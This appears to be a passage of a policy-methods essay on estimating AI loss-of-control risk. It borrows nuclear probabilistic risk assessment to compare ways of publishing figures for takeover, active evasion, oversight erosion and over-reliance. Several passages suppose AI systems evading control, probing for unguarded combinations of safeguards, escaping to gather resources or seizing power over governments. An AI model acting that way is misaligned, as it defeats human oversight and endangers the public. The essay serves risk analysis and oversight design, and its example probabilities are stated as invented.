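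To find the chance that a system fails, engineers use a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to its possible causes. A water system might fail because its pump doesn't start or because a valve stays shut. A "cut set" is any combination of events that is enough to cause the failure. Unlike the paths of an event tree, cut sets can overlap, because the pump and the valve might both fail on the same day.

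NRC's *An Example Risk Calculation*, an appendix to the study, follows one path at Surry. The grid fails, the reactor's emergency generators don't start, and the only cooling pump that runs on steam instead of electricity runs out of water. This path has 216 cut sets. The most likely one consists of nine events:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | 0.0994 a year |
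| Generator 1 does not start | 0.0133 |
| Generator 2 works and supplies the other reactor | 0.966 |
| Generator 3 does not start | 0.0133 |
| Grid power does not return within an hour | 0.44 |
| Staff do not get a generator working within an hour | 0.90 |
| Relief valves on the reactor's own cooling circuit close properly | 0.973 |
| A relief valve on the steam circuit sticks open | 0.0675 |
| Operators do not open the valve to the reserve water tank | 0.0762 |

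The stuck valve lets steam escape, so the pump empties its main tank in just over an hour. Multiplying the nine numbers gives 3.4 in 100 million a year, or about once in 30 million years. Adding the frequencies of all 216 cut sets gives 24 in 100 million a year. These values come from one of 200 runs of the calculation, each with different assumptions about the uncertain quantities.

The list includes the success of generator 2 because the NRC counts the failure of all three generators under a different path. Without that success, the two paths would overlap.

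### When adding is safe

Suppose two cut sets each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and are independent. The chance of both is 1 in 100 million, so their sum is only 0.005% too high. Engineers call this shortcut the rare-event approximation. It gets worse as the probabilities grow:

| Probability of each | Sum | Chance of at least one, if independent | Sum is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.019999% | 0.005% |
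| 1% | 2% | 1.99% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 19% | 5% |
| 30% | 60% | 51% | 18% |
| 90% | 180% | 99% | 82% |

Real cut sets are rarely independent. All 216 in the Surry example begin with the same loss of grid power. The approximation usually still holds. If the grid fails with a probability of 1 in 10, and two unrelated faults each then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core, each cut set has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance of both cut sets occurring is 1 in 10 million, which is ten times higher than if they were independent, but still only a thousandth of each cut set's own probability. The sum is accurate because the two faults remain rare even after the grid has failed.

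Failures are no longer rare after a very strong earthquake, which is a known problem in earthquake analysis. Suppose such an earthquake strikes once in 10,000 years, and each of two cut sets then has a 90% chance of occurring. Adding those chances gives 1.8 damaged cores per earthquake, although the reactor has only one core. The mistake is easy to miss because the final figure, 0.018% a year, looks small enough for adding to be safe.

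Leaving out the probability that a system works causes a similar error. The NRC sometimes omitted it from its calculations because it is very close to 1 for a system that almost always works. But if an earthquake leaves a system with only a 10% chance of working, treating that chance as 1 makes every path in which the system works look ten times too likely.

One remedy is to combine the cut sets as if they were independent, which gives 99% for two cut sets with a probability of 90% each. The result never exceeds 100%, but it is exact only if the cut sets are independent. Software can also calculate the overlaps directly when engineers have a complete fault tree.

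Reactor engineers can usually ignore the overlap between cut sets, but estimates for AI are often in the tens of per cent, which makes the overlap too large to ignore.

### Adding up the hazards

Engineers group accidents by the hazard that starts them. "Internal events" include equipment faults and operator errors, while fires, floods and earthquakes have their own groups. By tradition, the NRC counts the loss of grid power as an internal event and a fire inside the plant as an external one, but these odd labels do no harm as long as everyone uses them the same way. An earthquake that cuts the power lines and starts a fire belongs under earthquakes, because the earthquake came first.

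For Surry, NRC gave these estimates of how often each hazard would damage the core. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

| Hazard group | Median, per million reactor-years | Mean, per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Internal events | 23 | 40 |
| Fire | 8.3 | 11 |
| Earthquake, Livermore data | 15 | 120 |
| Earthquake, industry data | 6.1 | 25 |

NRC left out floods, hurricanes, tornadoes and aircraft crashes because it considered them too infrequent at the site to matter.

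The two rows for earthquakes are alternative estimates of the same risk. One uses Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's data on how often strong shaking occurs, and the other uses data from the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds. Both use the same model of the plant. The Livermore team allowed for much more uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance, while the industry team divided the region into finer zones. The NRC considered both methods sound and published both results.

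Adding the means gives a total of 171 per million reactor-years with the Livermore data and 76 with the industry data. Earthquakes make up 70% of the first total and 33% of the second, so the separate figures show that the main disagreement is about geology. The overlap between hazards is negligible, since even with the higher earthquake figure, the chance of a damaging fire and a damaging earthquake in the same year is about one in a billion. Nearly all the uncertainty about the total comes from the estimates for each hazard.

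The ranking also depends on whether means or medians are used. Internal events rank first by median whichever earthquake data are used, but earthquakes rank first by mean with the Livermore data, because a small chance of a very high frequency raises the mean but hardly affects the median.

Means are also the only figures in the table that readers can safely add. The NRC divided Surry's internal events into seven kinds of accident. The means for the seven kinds add up to 40, which is also the mean for the whole group, but the medians add up to only about 16, compared with a group median of 23. The medians in the 2020 survey of AI researchers failed to add up for the same reason.

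Even means can mislead when analysts have studied some hazards more realistically than others. The NRC cautions against simply adding hazard groups in that case, in Regulatory Guide 1.174 and in NUREG-1855, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). Suppose internal events and fires each damage the core 10 times per million reactor-years, but the fire analysts make pessimistic assumptions and report 40. The reported total is then 50, which is 2.5 times the true total of 20. The plant's owner might also spend most of the safety budget on fires, because they seem to account for 80% of the risk.

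Analysts can safely leave out a hazard that looks negligible even under the most pessimistic assumptions, as the NRC did with several of the lesser external hazards. But these assumptions become a problem when analysts add the resulting estimates into a total.

The subject is large enough that the International Atomic Energy Agency has devoted a separate publication to it, *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations*.

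### How far an accident goes

Reactor studies also divide accidents by severity. A damaged core may harm nobody if the containment, the thick building around the reactor, holds. The 2022 edition of the main American risk assessment standard, published by the American Nuclear Society (ANS), covers how often the core suffers damage and how often a large amount of radioactive material escapes early. Some studies go on to estimate deaths and other harm outside the plant.

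These levels are nested, because every large early release from a reactor accident follows core damage. Engineers divide core damage into mutually exclusive outcomes so that they can add the figures. For internal events at Surry, NRC estimated that the containment would hold in 81% of cases, fail late in 6% and fail early in 1%. In the remaining 12%, radioactive material would bypass the containment, for example through a broken steam generator tube.

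Which kind of accident matters most depends on how severe an outcome is being considered. Total losses of electric power account for about two-thirds of the core damage from internal events at Surry. But most of the risk of death comes from bypass accidents, where radioactive material gets around the containment and much more of it can escape. An owner who wanted to protect the reactor might improve the power supply, while a government that wanted to protect the neighbours would worry more about the valves and tubes that could let material out this way.

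The NRC didn't publish an estimate of deaths from reactor accidents caused by earthquakes in its summary. It wanted to compare those deaths with deaths from the earthquake as a whole, because an earthquake strong enough to damage the reactor would probably also destroy houses and perhaps dams. But it had no agreed method for estimating the losses from that other destruction. Forecasters have a similar difficulty when they must decide how much of a pandemic to attribute to AI.

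Fixing one cause can also prevent accidents that another fix would have prevented. NRC calculated how much the frequency of core damage from internal events would fall if particular failures never happened:

- Without losses of grid power, it would fall by about 61%.
- If generator 1 always started, it would fall by about 25%.
- If power always came back between three and seven hours after the grid failed, it would fall by about 24%.
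- If staff could always repair the generators, it would fall by 18% to 21%.

These reductions add up to at least 128%, for the same reason that the shares of heart disease due to different habits can add up to more than 100%. Each accident still belongs to only one category. An assessment can therefore count each possible future once and still show how much each of several overlapping causes contributes.

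### One cause, several failures

The Surry example multiplies 0.0133 by 0.0133 to get the chance that two generators both fail to start, which is about 1 in 5,700. This is correct only if the failures are unrelated. A bad batch of fuel or a mistake that a mechanic repeats on each machine could stop both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The NRC handled such failures with a version of the "beta factor" method. In its simplest form, the beta factor is the share of a machine's failures that come from a cause that also disables an identical machine. If it were 5% for the generators (an invented figure), the probability of a shared cause stopping both would be 0.05 × 0.0133, or about 0.07%. Adding the chance that both fail separately gives about 0.08%, nearly five times the probability if all failures were unrelated.

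Good design can reduce these shared weaknesses. Each generator at Surry cools itself and has its own battery for starting. According to the NRC, this removes possible common causes of failure that were important at Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf, two of the other plants in the study.

Fires and earthquakes are dangerous partly because they can both start an accident and disable the safeguards against it. At Surry, a fire in one electrical room could destroy the cables of both systems that cool the seals on the reactor's main pumps. The seals would then leak, and one of the disabled systems is also supposed to replace the lost water. Unless operators brought in water from the second reactor, the core would be damaged even if nothing else failed. An earthquake could damage both the insulators on the plant's connection to the grid and the emergency generators.

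The best-known real case is the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, and the emergency generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami much higher than the plant was designed for flooded almost all of the generators, along with the electrical equipment that distributed their power. Having several generators gave little protection because the same wave could reach nearly all of them, and three reactor cores melted.

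Fukushima also shows a problem with estimating risk one reactor at a time. Suppose three reactors on one site each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage in a year. The expected number of damaged cores is 3 in 10,000, regardless of how the accidents are related. If the only possible cause is a tsunami that damages all three cores, the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000, but every accident involves three reactors. The emergency services would need a very different plan for this than for an accident at one reactor. The NRC's later full-site risk study covers accidents in one or more reactors, as well as the spent fuel stored on the site. An AI assessment would similarly need to allow for simultaneous failures where thousands of organisations use copies of the same model.

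### The summary that lost its endorsement

NRC's first attempt at a complete risk assessment was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which covered the Surry and Peach Bottom plants. In the accompanying press release, NRC said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings, NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

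The group thought the study's methods were a substantial advance. But it found that the executive summary was "a poor description of the contents of the report" and didn't emphasize the uncertainties enough. It also concluded that the study greatly understated its margins of error, partly because the data were thin and nobody could yet quantify common-cause failures. The group couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low.

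In January 1979, the NRC accepted these findings in a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and no longer considered the study's figure for overall accident risk reliable. Its staff could send out copies of the study only with the review and the statement.

NRC still told staff to use the study's components where the data were good enough, for example to compare the importance of different accidents or alternative designs. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. According to NRC, the two main investigations of the accident recommended using probabilistic risk assessment more.

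The overall figure was the most quotable result of the 1975 study and also the least reliable. This is a good reason to publish the parts of a risk estimate, but publishing them does not prevent misuse of the total. The study contained many detailed results, and its summary still gave readers too much confidence in the overall figure.

The 1990 study gave ranges for its main results, partly in response to the criticism. For internal events at Surry, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 6.8 to 130 damaged cores per million reactor-years. *Perspectives and Uses*, the last part of the study, advises caution about any frequency below 10 per million, because events outside the analysis could matter more.

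Separate figures show what changed between the two studies, as they did for the climate tipping points. Between 1975 and 1990, the central estimate for internal events at Surry fell from 46 to 23 per million reactor-years. Leaks of cooling water accounted for most of the estimated core damage in the earlier study, and power failures did in the later one. After discovering that pump seals could fail, analysts estimated that small leaks would begin ten times as often. But Surry had connected the safety systems of its two reactors so that each could help the other, which more than offset the extra leaks.

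The NRC says there is no uniquely correct way to group accidents, and that the categories are a matter of convenience. It also warns that a category can dominate the results without being a serious problem if the total is very low. Eliminating that category would only make the next one dominant.

### What reactors have that AI does not

Reactor engineers have drawings of every pipe and records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. The NRC used operating data from all American commercial plants, but substituted a plant's own data where they were available and clearly different. Nobody has a comparable inventory of the ways people might lose control of AI, or a rate for each one. AI systems also change so quickly that an analysis of current models could be out of date within a year.

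Reactor studies also rely on expert judgement, so the contrast is only partial. The NRC convened seven panels of three to ten experts for questions it couldn't answer from data, such as how badly the pump seals would leak without cooling. The experts had one to four months to prepare. They discussed their methods but gave their probabilities in private, so that they wouldn't drift towards agreement. Most of the questions were about how steel, steam and concrete behave, so experiments and physical calculations could at least narrow the answers.

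An event tree would avoid double counting for AI too, because its paths exclude one another whatever their probabilities. But researchers would have to guess many of the branches, whereas engineers can build a nearly complete tree for a reactor because they know which systems should respond and in what order. Like a Bayesian network, an event tree can't contain loops, so researchers would need dated steps to show over-reliance and the erosion of oversight reinforcing each other.

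The 2022 ANS standard for reactor studies excludes sabotage and terrorism, two subjects close to the centre of the AI problem. Unlike a valve that sticks by accident, a saboteur can choose the worst moment and look for the one combination of failures that nobody has guarded against. An AI system that is trying to evade control might do the same, so its chance of getting past three safeguards could be much higher than an estimate based on testing each safeguard against ordinary faults.

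The NRC also says its method can't measure well how seriously each plant's management takes safety. The closest counterpart for AI is oversight erosion. In five years, a company may have the same monitoring software and written procedures, but its staff may have stopped reading the alerts.

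## Should an AI assessment publish separate estimates, and in what form?

Separate estimates are most useful to readers deciding how to respond to a particular danger, but they do the most harm when readers add them up. Several objections to separate estimates apply to numerical estimates of any kind, and others apply only to certain ways of defining the categories. A panel therefore has to choose a format as well as decide whether to split the risk.

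### The case for separate estimates

Takeover, active evasion, oversight erosion and over-reliance call for different remedies. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, drew on 14 expert interviews to study how outsiders could detect a loss of control. To find an AI agent that has escaped and is gathering resources, they would look for unexpected network connections and for traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. To find an agent that an institution deployed legitimately but that has drifted beyond what its operators intended, they would read procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings. They also concluded that loss of control may involve no evasion, because operators check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful. Monitoring would then have to cover the operators as well as the agent.

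This is a good reason to describe the dangers separately, but not necessarily to give each its own probability. A government that can afford only one monitoring team still needs some idea of which danger is more pressing, but Bollinger and colleagues make that judgement without estimating probabilities. They put the drifting agent first because it requires only capabilities that AI systems already have.

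Separate estimates can also make a remedy look less useful than it is. In the invented example used to show double counting, the chance of evasion is 43% if oversight erodes and 10% if it doesn't. If erosion causes the whole difference, preventing it would also cut the overall chance of evasion from 20% to 10%. A reader who looked only at the entry for erosion would miss this benefit.

The evidence for each notion also differs. Researchers have run many experiments on deception and resistance to shutdown, but most of the evidence on over-reliance comes from studies of individual users, and hardly anyone has measured oversight erosion. A single figure with one confidence rating would hide these differences. However, Uuk and colleagues warn that loss-of-control risks may look less well supported than comparably dangerous risks with simpler causes, and they advise regulators not to hold both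 to the same standard of proof.

A single figure can also make a disagreement about words look like a disagreement about risk. Suppose two experts accept every number in the invented example. When asked for the probability of loss of control, one thinks of takeover and says 5%, while the other thinks of all four notions and says 51%. Their answers differ by a factor of about ten even though they agree about the risk.

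The same problem arises in European law. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that an AI system can seem unlikely to cause harm if the event is defined as harm from one interaction, but very likely to cause harm if the event is defined as harm from at least one interaction during the year.

A panel could make sure its members are estimating the same event by defining one event carefully and asking only about that. Splitting the estimate into four categories would give the panel four definitions to argue about, but having to write four questions would also make it more likely to notice that its members had different events in mind.

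Stix and colleagues argue that without a usable definition of loss of control, officials may raise the alarm over minor incidents and miss real warning signs. They fear false alarms would lead people to dismiss the whole danger as speculative. Other industries offer little help with the definition. Stix and colleagues found the term applied to cars that skid off the driver's intended path and to infections that spread uncontrollably. They propose a scale of severity, so a panel could also clarify the term by dividing it by degree instead of kind.

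Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that specific risks are easier to act on. They object to treating rogue AI agents as inherently catastrophic on the assumption that an endless list of dangers will follow. They would instead identify particular dangers and build defences against each, starting with cyberattacks, which agents can carry out autonomously. They also mention biological risks and military AI.

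These categories don't match the four notions. An AI agent's cyberattack, for example, might involve evasion, result from a lack of oversight, or be a step towards takeover. The argument therefore supports being specific, but not dividing the risk into the four notions or putting a probability on each. The same two computer scientists have argued strongly against assigning such probabilities.

### The case against

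In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor regard estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction as guesses that seem more authoritative because they are numbers. They accept that some other risks can have meaningful probabilities. Insurers have records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

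Track records can't show which group is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second. The problem is worse for separate estimates, because splitting a risk usually makes each part smaller. If four dangers each had a one-in-a-million chance, the second forecaster would give each 1%, and the sum of 4% would be 10,000 times too high.

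The objection that there are no past cases to learn from is strongest for takeover and weakest for over-reliance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects, because these events are less unusual and forecasters can build a record of predicting them. Inspectors could count each year how many hospitals could work for a week without AI, and forecasters could learn from the results. So the objection is partly an argument for treating the kinds of loss of control separately, perhaps by publishing a number for over-reliance and none for takeover.

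A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. The reply defends probabilities because they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately, and because they complement scenarios and qualitative predictions. Verbal forecasts are harder to check. If a panel says takeover is "a serious possibility" and it doesn't happen, nobody can tell whether the panel was wrong.

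Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop feared very detailed models would give a false sense of accuracy, because with poor data the results depend heavily on weakly supported assumptions. Rough estimates can still be useful for choosing between policies. For example, two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which of three safeguards would reduce it most.

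A panel that decides it can't defend numerical estimates can still report on each notion of loss of control separately, by describing its likelihood in words or grading the evidence. It should then explain what the lack of a number means. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains in the press release for its September brief that the brief doesn't predict severe loss of control, but also doesn't treat uncertainty about it as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

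Another objection is that people will misuse separate figures. With the numbers in the example, a company that opposes regulation could quote the 5% for takeover, a campaign group could quote the 40% for over-reliance, and a careless journalist could add everything up to 95%. A single figure can mislead people too, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found with its 1975 reactor study. A panel can discourage adding by publishing the chance of at least one event next to the separate figures, so that readers don't need to work out a total. Selective quotation is harder to discourage, but if all the figures are in one table, critics can easily point out what somebody has left out.

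People also disagree about the boundaries between categories. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers largely saw the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents pursued goals their developers hadn't intended. Cybersecurity specialists mostly blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions. The safety researchers might therefore classify the incident as active evasion, and the cybersecurity specialists might classify it as a failure of oversight.

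Stix and colleagues had the same difficulty with published scenarios. They grouped their 12 scenarios by outcome, such as a pandemic, a war or human extinction, because most involved several mechanisms that they couldn't consistently separate. Active evasion and oversight erosion are both mechanisms of this kind. Disputes over which one an incident involves matter fairly little when categories overlap, because the incident can count as both, but they matter more when each event can have only one label. A panel could check how serious the problem is by asking its members to classify the same dozen stories independently before they estimate anything.

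Any list of dangers will also be incomplete. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model covering only some scenarios gives something like a lower bound on the risk, which makes it a poor basis for declaring an AI system safe. Cybersecurity specialists share a catalogue of attack methods, but nobody has an equivalent for loss of control, or an objective test of when a list of scenarios is long enough. Double counting makes the sum of the separate estimates too high and missing dangers make it too low, and there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

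A panel can reduce both errors by estimating the overlap and adding a residual category for dangers it hasn't listed. Its estimate for that category will probably be too low, since people tend to underestimate causes that aren't named for them, but leaving the category out amounts to estimating it at zero.

### Five formats

The table shows several ways a panel could present the judgements in the invented example. Where it gives four figures, they are for takeover, evasion, erosion and over-reliance, in that order.

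| Format | In the example | What it shows | What it hides | What experts must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One figure for at least one | 51% | Whether any of the four is likely | Which one, and how bad it would be | One number |
| Four overlapping figures, with a warning against adding | 5%, 20%, 30%, 40% | The full likelihood of each notion | How often they occur together | Four numbers |
| Exclusive categories, with each future under its gravest notion | 5%, 15%, 17%, 14% | Parts that add up to 51% | Lesser notions that accompany graver ones | Four numbers, three of which must leave out graver notions |
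| Conditional chain | Takeover given evasion, 25% | How one event changes the chance of the next | Routes outside the chain | Six numbers in the simplest version |
| Separate evidence grades | For example, "limited" for takeover | How well supported each concern is | How likely each one is | Four grades, and rules for assigning them |

The single figure is easy to remember, and it leaves readers no overlapping estimates to add together by mistake. It would suit a government that only wants to know whether to prepare for loss of control at all. But 14 of the 51 percentage points come from futures with over-reliance and nothing worse, and only five come from futures with a takeover. The figure can also stay the same when one of the risks changes greatly. If the chance of takeover rose from 5% to 20% and the chance of evasion stayed at 20%, the total would still be 51%, because every takeover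 already counts as evasion.

Four overlapping figures would reveal that increase. They are also easy to update, because new evidence about hospitals might change the figure for over-reliance without changing the others. But readers can easily miss the warning, which the 2025 Delphi study of 24 AI risks put in a footnote. Also asking experts for the chance of at least one event would protect readers better, because it would give them the right total.

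Of the five formats, only exclusive categories give several likelihoods that readers can safely add. But each label has to be precise. The 17% is the probability of erosion without a serious evasion, while the total probability of erosion is 30%. An official who mistook the first figure for the second would underestimate the probability of erosion by almost half.

Exclusive figures can also change in misleading ways. In 11 of the 100 futures in the example, oversight erodes and people over-rely on AI, but no system seriously evades control. If systems also seriously evaded control in those 11 futures, the exclusive figure for erosion would fall from 17% to 6%, even though oversight would be eroding just as often as before.

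The conditional chain is useful when one of the events has already happened. Takeover has a 5% chance across all futures, but a 25% chance in futures with a serious evasion. That 25% applies to a whole decade with at least one serious evasion, not to each incident. If such a decade typically had five serious evasions, each equally likely to lead to takeover, the chance per incident would be about 6%.

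The 25% is also an average over quite different situations. Suppose that four of the five futures with a takeover also involve erosion and over-reliance. Takeover then occurs in 4 of the 13 futures where all of evasion, erosion and over-reliance occur (31%), but in only 1 of the other 7 futures with evasion (14%). Multiplying along the whole chain gives

40% × 60% × 54% × 31% = 4%,

where each percentage after the first assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The result is lower than the 5% for takeover because the remaining takeover happens by another route.

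With evidence grades, assessors don't have to invent a probability. A research funder could use the grades to decide where new experiments would help most, and Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence for a potentially irreversible danger is a reason to invest in better tests. The grades are less useful to a minister who must choose which of two dangers to address, since the one with weaker evidence may still be more likely. Readers may also mistake a grade such as "weakly plausible" for a probability.

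Jackson and colleagues expect different decisions to require different models of risk, and they also require different formats for the estimates. A regulator who wants to know whether the total risk is acceptable needs the probability that at least one kind of loss of control will occur, preferably with a cautious upper limit. An official choosing between safeguards needs conditional probabilities.

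The British government already uses different methods for sudden and slow dangers. Its *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) assesses the likelihood and impact of emergencies. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) covers 26 longer-term problems, including the effects of AI. The government considers probabilistic assessment less effective for these problems, so the analysis describes the current evidence, explores possible futures and maps how the problems could affect each other or make emergencies more likely.

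An AI panel could do something similar by publishing likelihoods for takeover and evasion, and measurements for erosion and over-reliance, such as the share of automated decisions that a person reads. Ministers might then pay less attention to the dangers without a probability when they set budgets. Some dangers also build up slowly and end suddenly, so they don't fit neatly into either group. Jarvis (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to a parliamentary question, that the National Risk Register refers to AI as a chronic risk, while a separate government register of AI risks includes loss-of-control scenarios.

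### Filing each future only once

American crime statistics used to have a rule like the one that counts each future only under the most serious kind of loss of control it involves. Police reported only the most serious offence in each incident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)*, so an incident involving both a burglary and an aggravated assault counted only as an assault. The newer system allows up to ten offences per incident.

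Dropping the rule made crime appear to rise, because it added offences that the old system had left out. According to *Effects of NIBRS2019* (2023), the changes for major crimes in 2019 were fairly small, since nearly 90% of incidents involved only one offence. The number of murders didn't change. The rule would hide much more in the AI example, where only 24 of the 51 futures contain exactly one notion.

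The gravest notion also doesn't have to come first. A panel that cared most about everyday dependence could put every future with over-reliance in that category, then sort the rest into erosion, takeover and evasion, in that order. Four of the five futures with a takeover would already be counted under over-reliance, so the figure for takeover would be 1%.

| Order of assignment | Takeover | Evasion | Erosion | Over-reliance | Total |
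|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, evasion, erosion, over-reliance | 5% | 15% | 17% | 14% | 51% |
| Over-reliance, erosion, takeover, evasion | 1% | 4% | 6% | 40% | 51% |
| Over-reliance, erosion, evasion, takeover | 0% | 5% | 6% | 40% | 51% |
| Average over all 24 orders | 1.5% | 9.5% | 15.5% | 24.5% | 51% |

Every row describes the same beliefs about the future. A newspaper could report the chance of takeover as 5%, 1% or zero, depending on a decision that might appear only in the methods section.

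Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they divide responsibility for a disease among its causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) describes research on chronic cough in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%. If smoking is counted first, dust gets the remaining 10.0%, but its share could be different if dust is counted first.

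Adjusting each share for the other cause doesn't always help. In another study that Mason and Tu discuss, a child's birth weight and how much processed meat the mother ate together accounted for 79% of cases of a childhood brain tumour. After adjustment, their separate shares were still 56% and 52%, which add up to 108%.

One solution is to average over every possible order. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* describes how this removes the effect of the order and gives each cause a single share. For the four notions, this is equivalent to dividing each future equally among the notions that occur in it. Takeover's share is then 1.5%, which is not the probability of any event. A government preparing for a takeover needs the probability that one occurs, which is still 5%.

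Mason and Tu prefer to count causes before their effects, for example smoking during pregnancy before the low birth weight it can lead to. For AI, this order would be over-reliance, erosion, evasion and takeover. That would leave takeover at zero, since every takeover involves evasion and would already be counted there. The order of causes is therefore a bad choice for warning people about the worst outcome, though it may be sensible for dividing responsibility.

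A panel could avoid choosing an order by reporting each combination separately. The example has eight combinations, including 14% for over-reliance alone, 9% for everything except takeover and 4% for all four. All eight figures add up to 51% and show every overlap, but experts would have to estimate eight numbers, and few readers would remember them.

### A specimen statement

A later assessment by the UN Panel could keep "loss of control", as defined in its September brief, as an umbrella term and add a statement like the one below, which gives overlapping figures and a total. All the numbers are invented, and most come from the example.

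> These estimates cover 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2036 and assume that the laws in force at the start do not change. Each main figure is the average of the experts' answers, and the range after it covers the middle 80% of them.
>
> - Takeover: 5% (0.5–15%), low confidence. AI systems evade human control and hold decisive power over at least one national government for 30 days or more, against human wishes.
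> - Active evasion: 20% (5–40%), medium confidence. An AI system gets past or misleads the people or mechanisms meant to control it, and this leads to more than 50 deaths, more than $1 billion in damage, or a takeover.
> - Oversight erosion: 30% (10–55%), low confidence. In at least one G20 country, most operators of critical infrastructure fail an independent test of whether their staff would notice and reverse a dangerous AI decision, although most would have passed in 2026.
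> - Over-reliance: 40% (20–65%), medium confidence. In at least one G20 country, most operators of critical infrastructure could not keep working for a week without AI.
> - Another kind of loss of control: 3% (0–10%), very low confidence. None of the four events above happens, but people lose control of AI in some other way, with comparably serious results.
> - At least one of these five: 54% (30–80%), low confidence.
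>
> The first four events can overlap, so readers should not add their figures. Every takeover also counts as active evasion. In about half of the futures in which people lose control, two or more of the first four events occur.

The residual category adds exactly three percentage points to the total because its definition excludes futures with any of the four named events. One example is a future in which people gradually handed a government's decisions to AI systems and couldn't take them back, provided that no system evaded control and the thresholds for erosion and over-reliance weren't met. Without this category, the panel would imply that its list was complete.

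Like the main figures, the ranges can't be added together. The ranges describe disagreement between experts, while the confidence ratings describe the evidence. All the experts could agree on 5% for takeover and still have little evidence for it. The panel would also have to publish the reasons behind the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every forecast should come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind it, because governments have to justify costly or restrictive policies to the public.

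Several of the thresholds are arbitrary. For example, a seizure of power that lasted 29 days instead of 30 would not count as a takeover, and would count as active evasion only if it also caused enough deaths or damage. But readers can see from the wording what the 5% refers to, and a critic who prefers a different threshold can ask the experts about that one.

Some panels would not publish these numbers. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors give a likelihood only when they have high or very high confidence in a finding, and none of the six figures meets that standard. A panel following this rule could keep the definitions, dates and explanation of the overlaps, but replace each percentage with a description of the evidence. On takeover, it might write: "There is limited evidence about whether AI systems could take and hold power over a government by 2036, and experts disagree about how likely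 this is."
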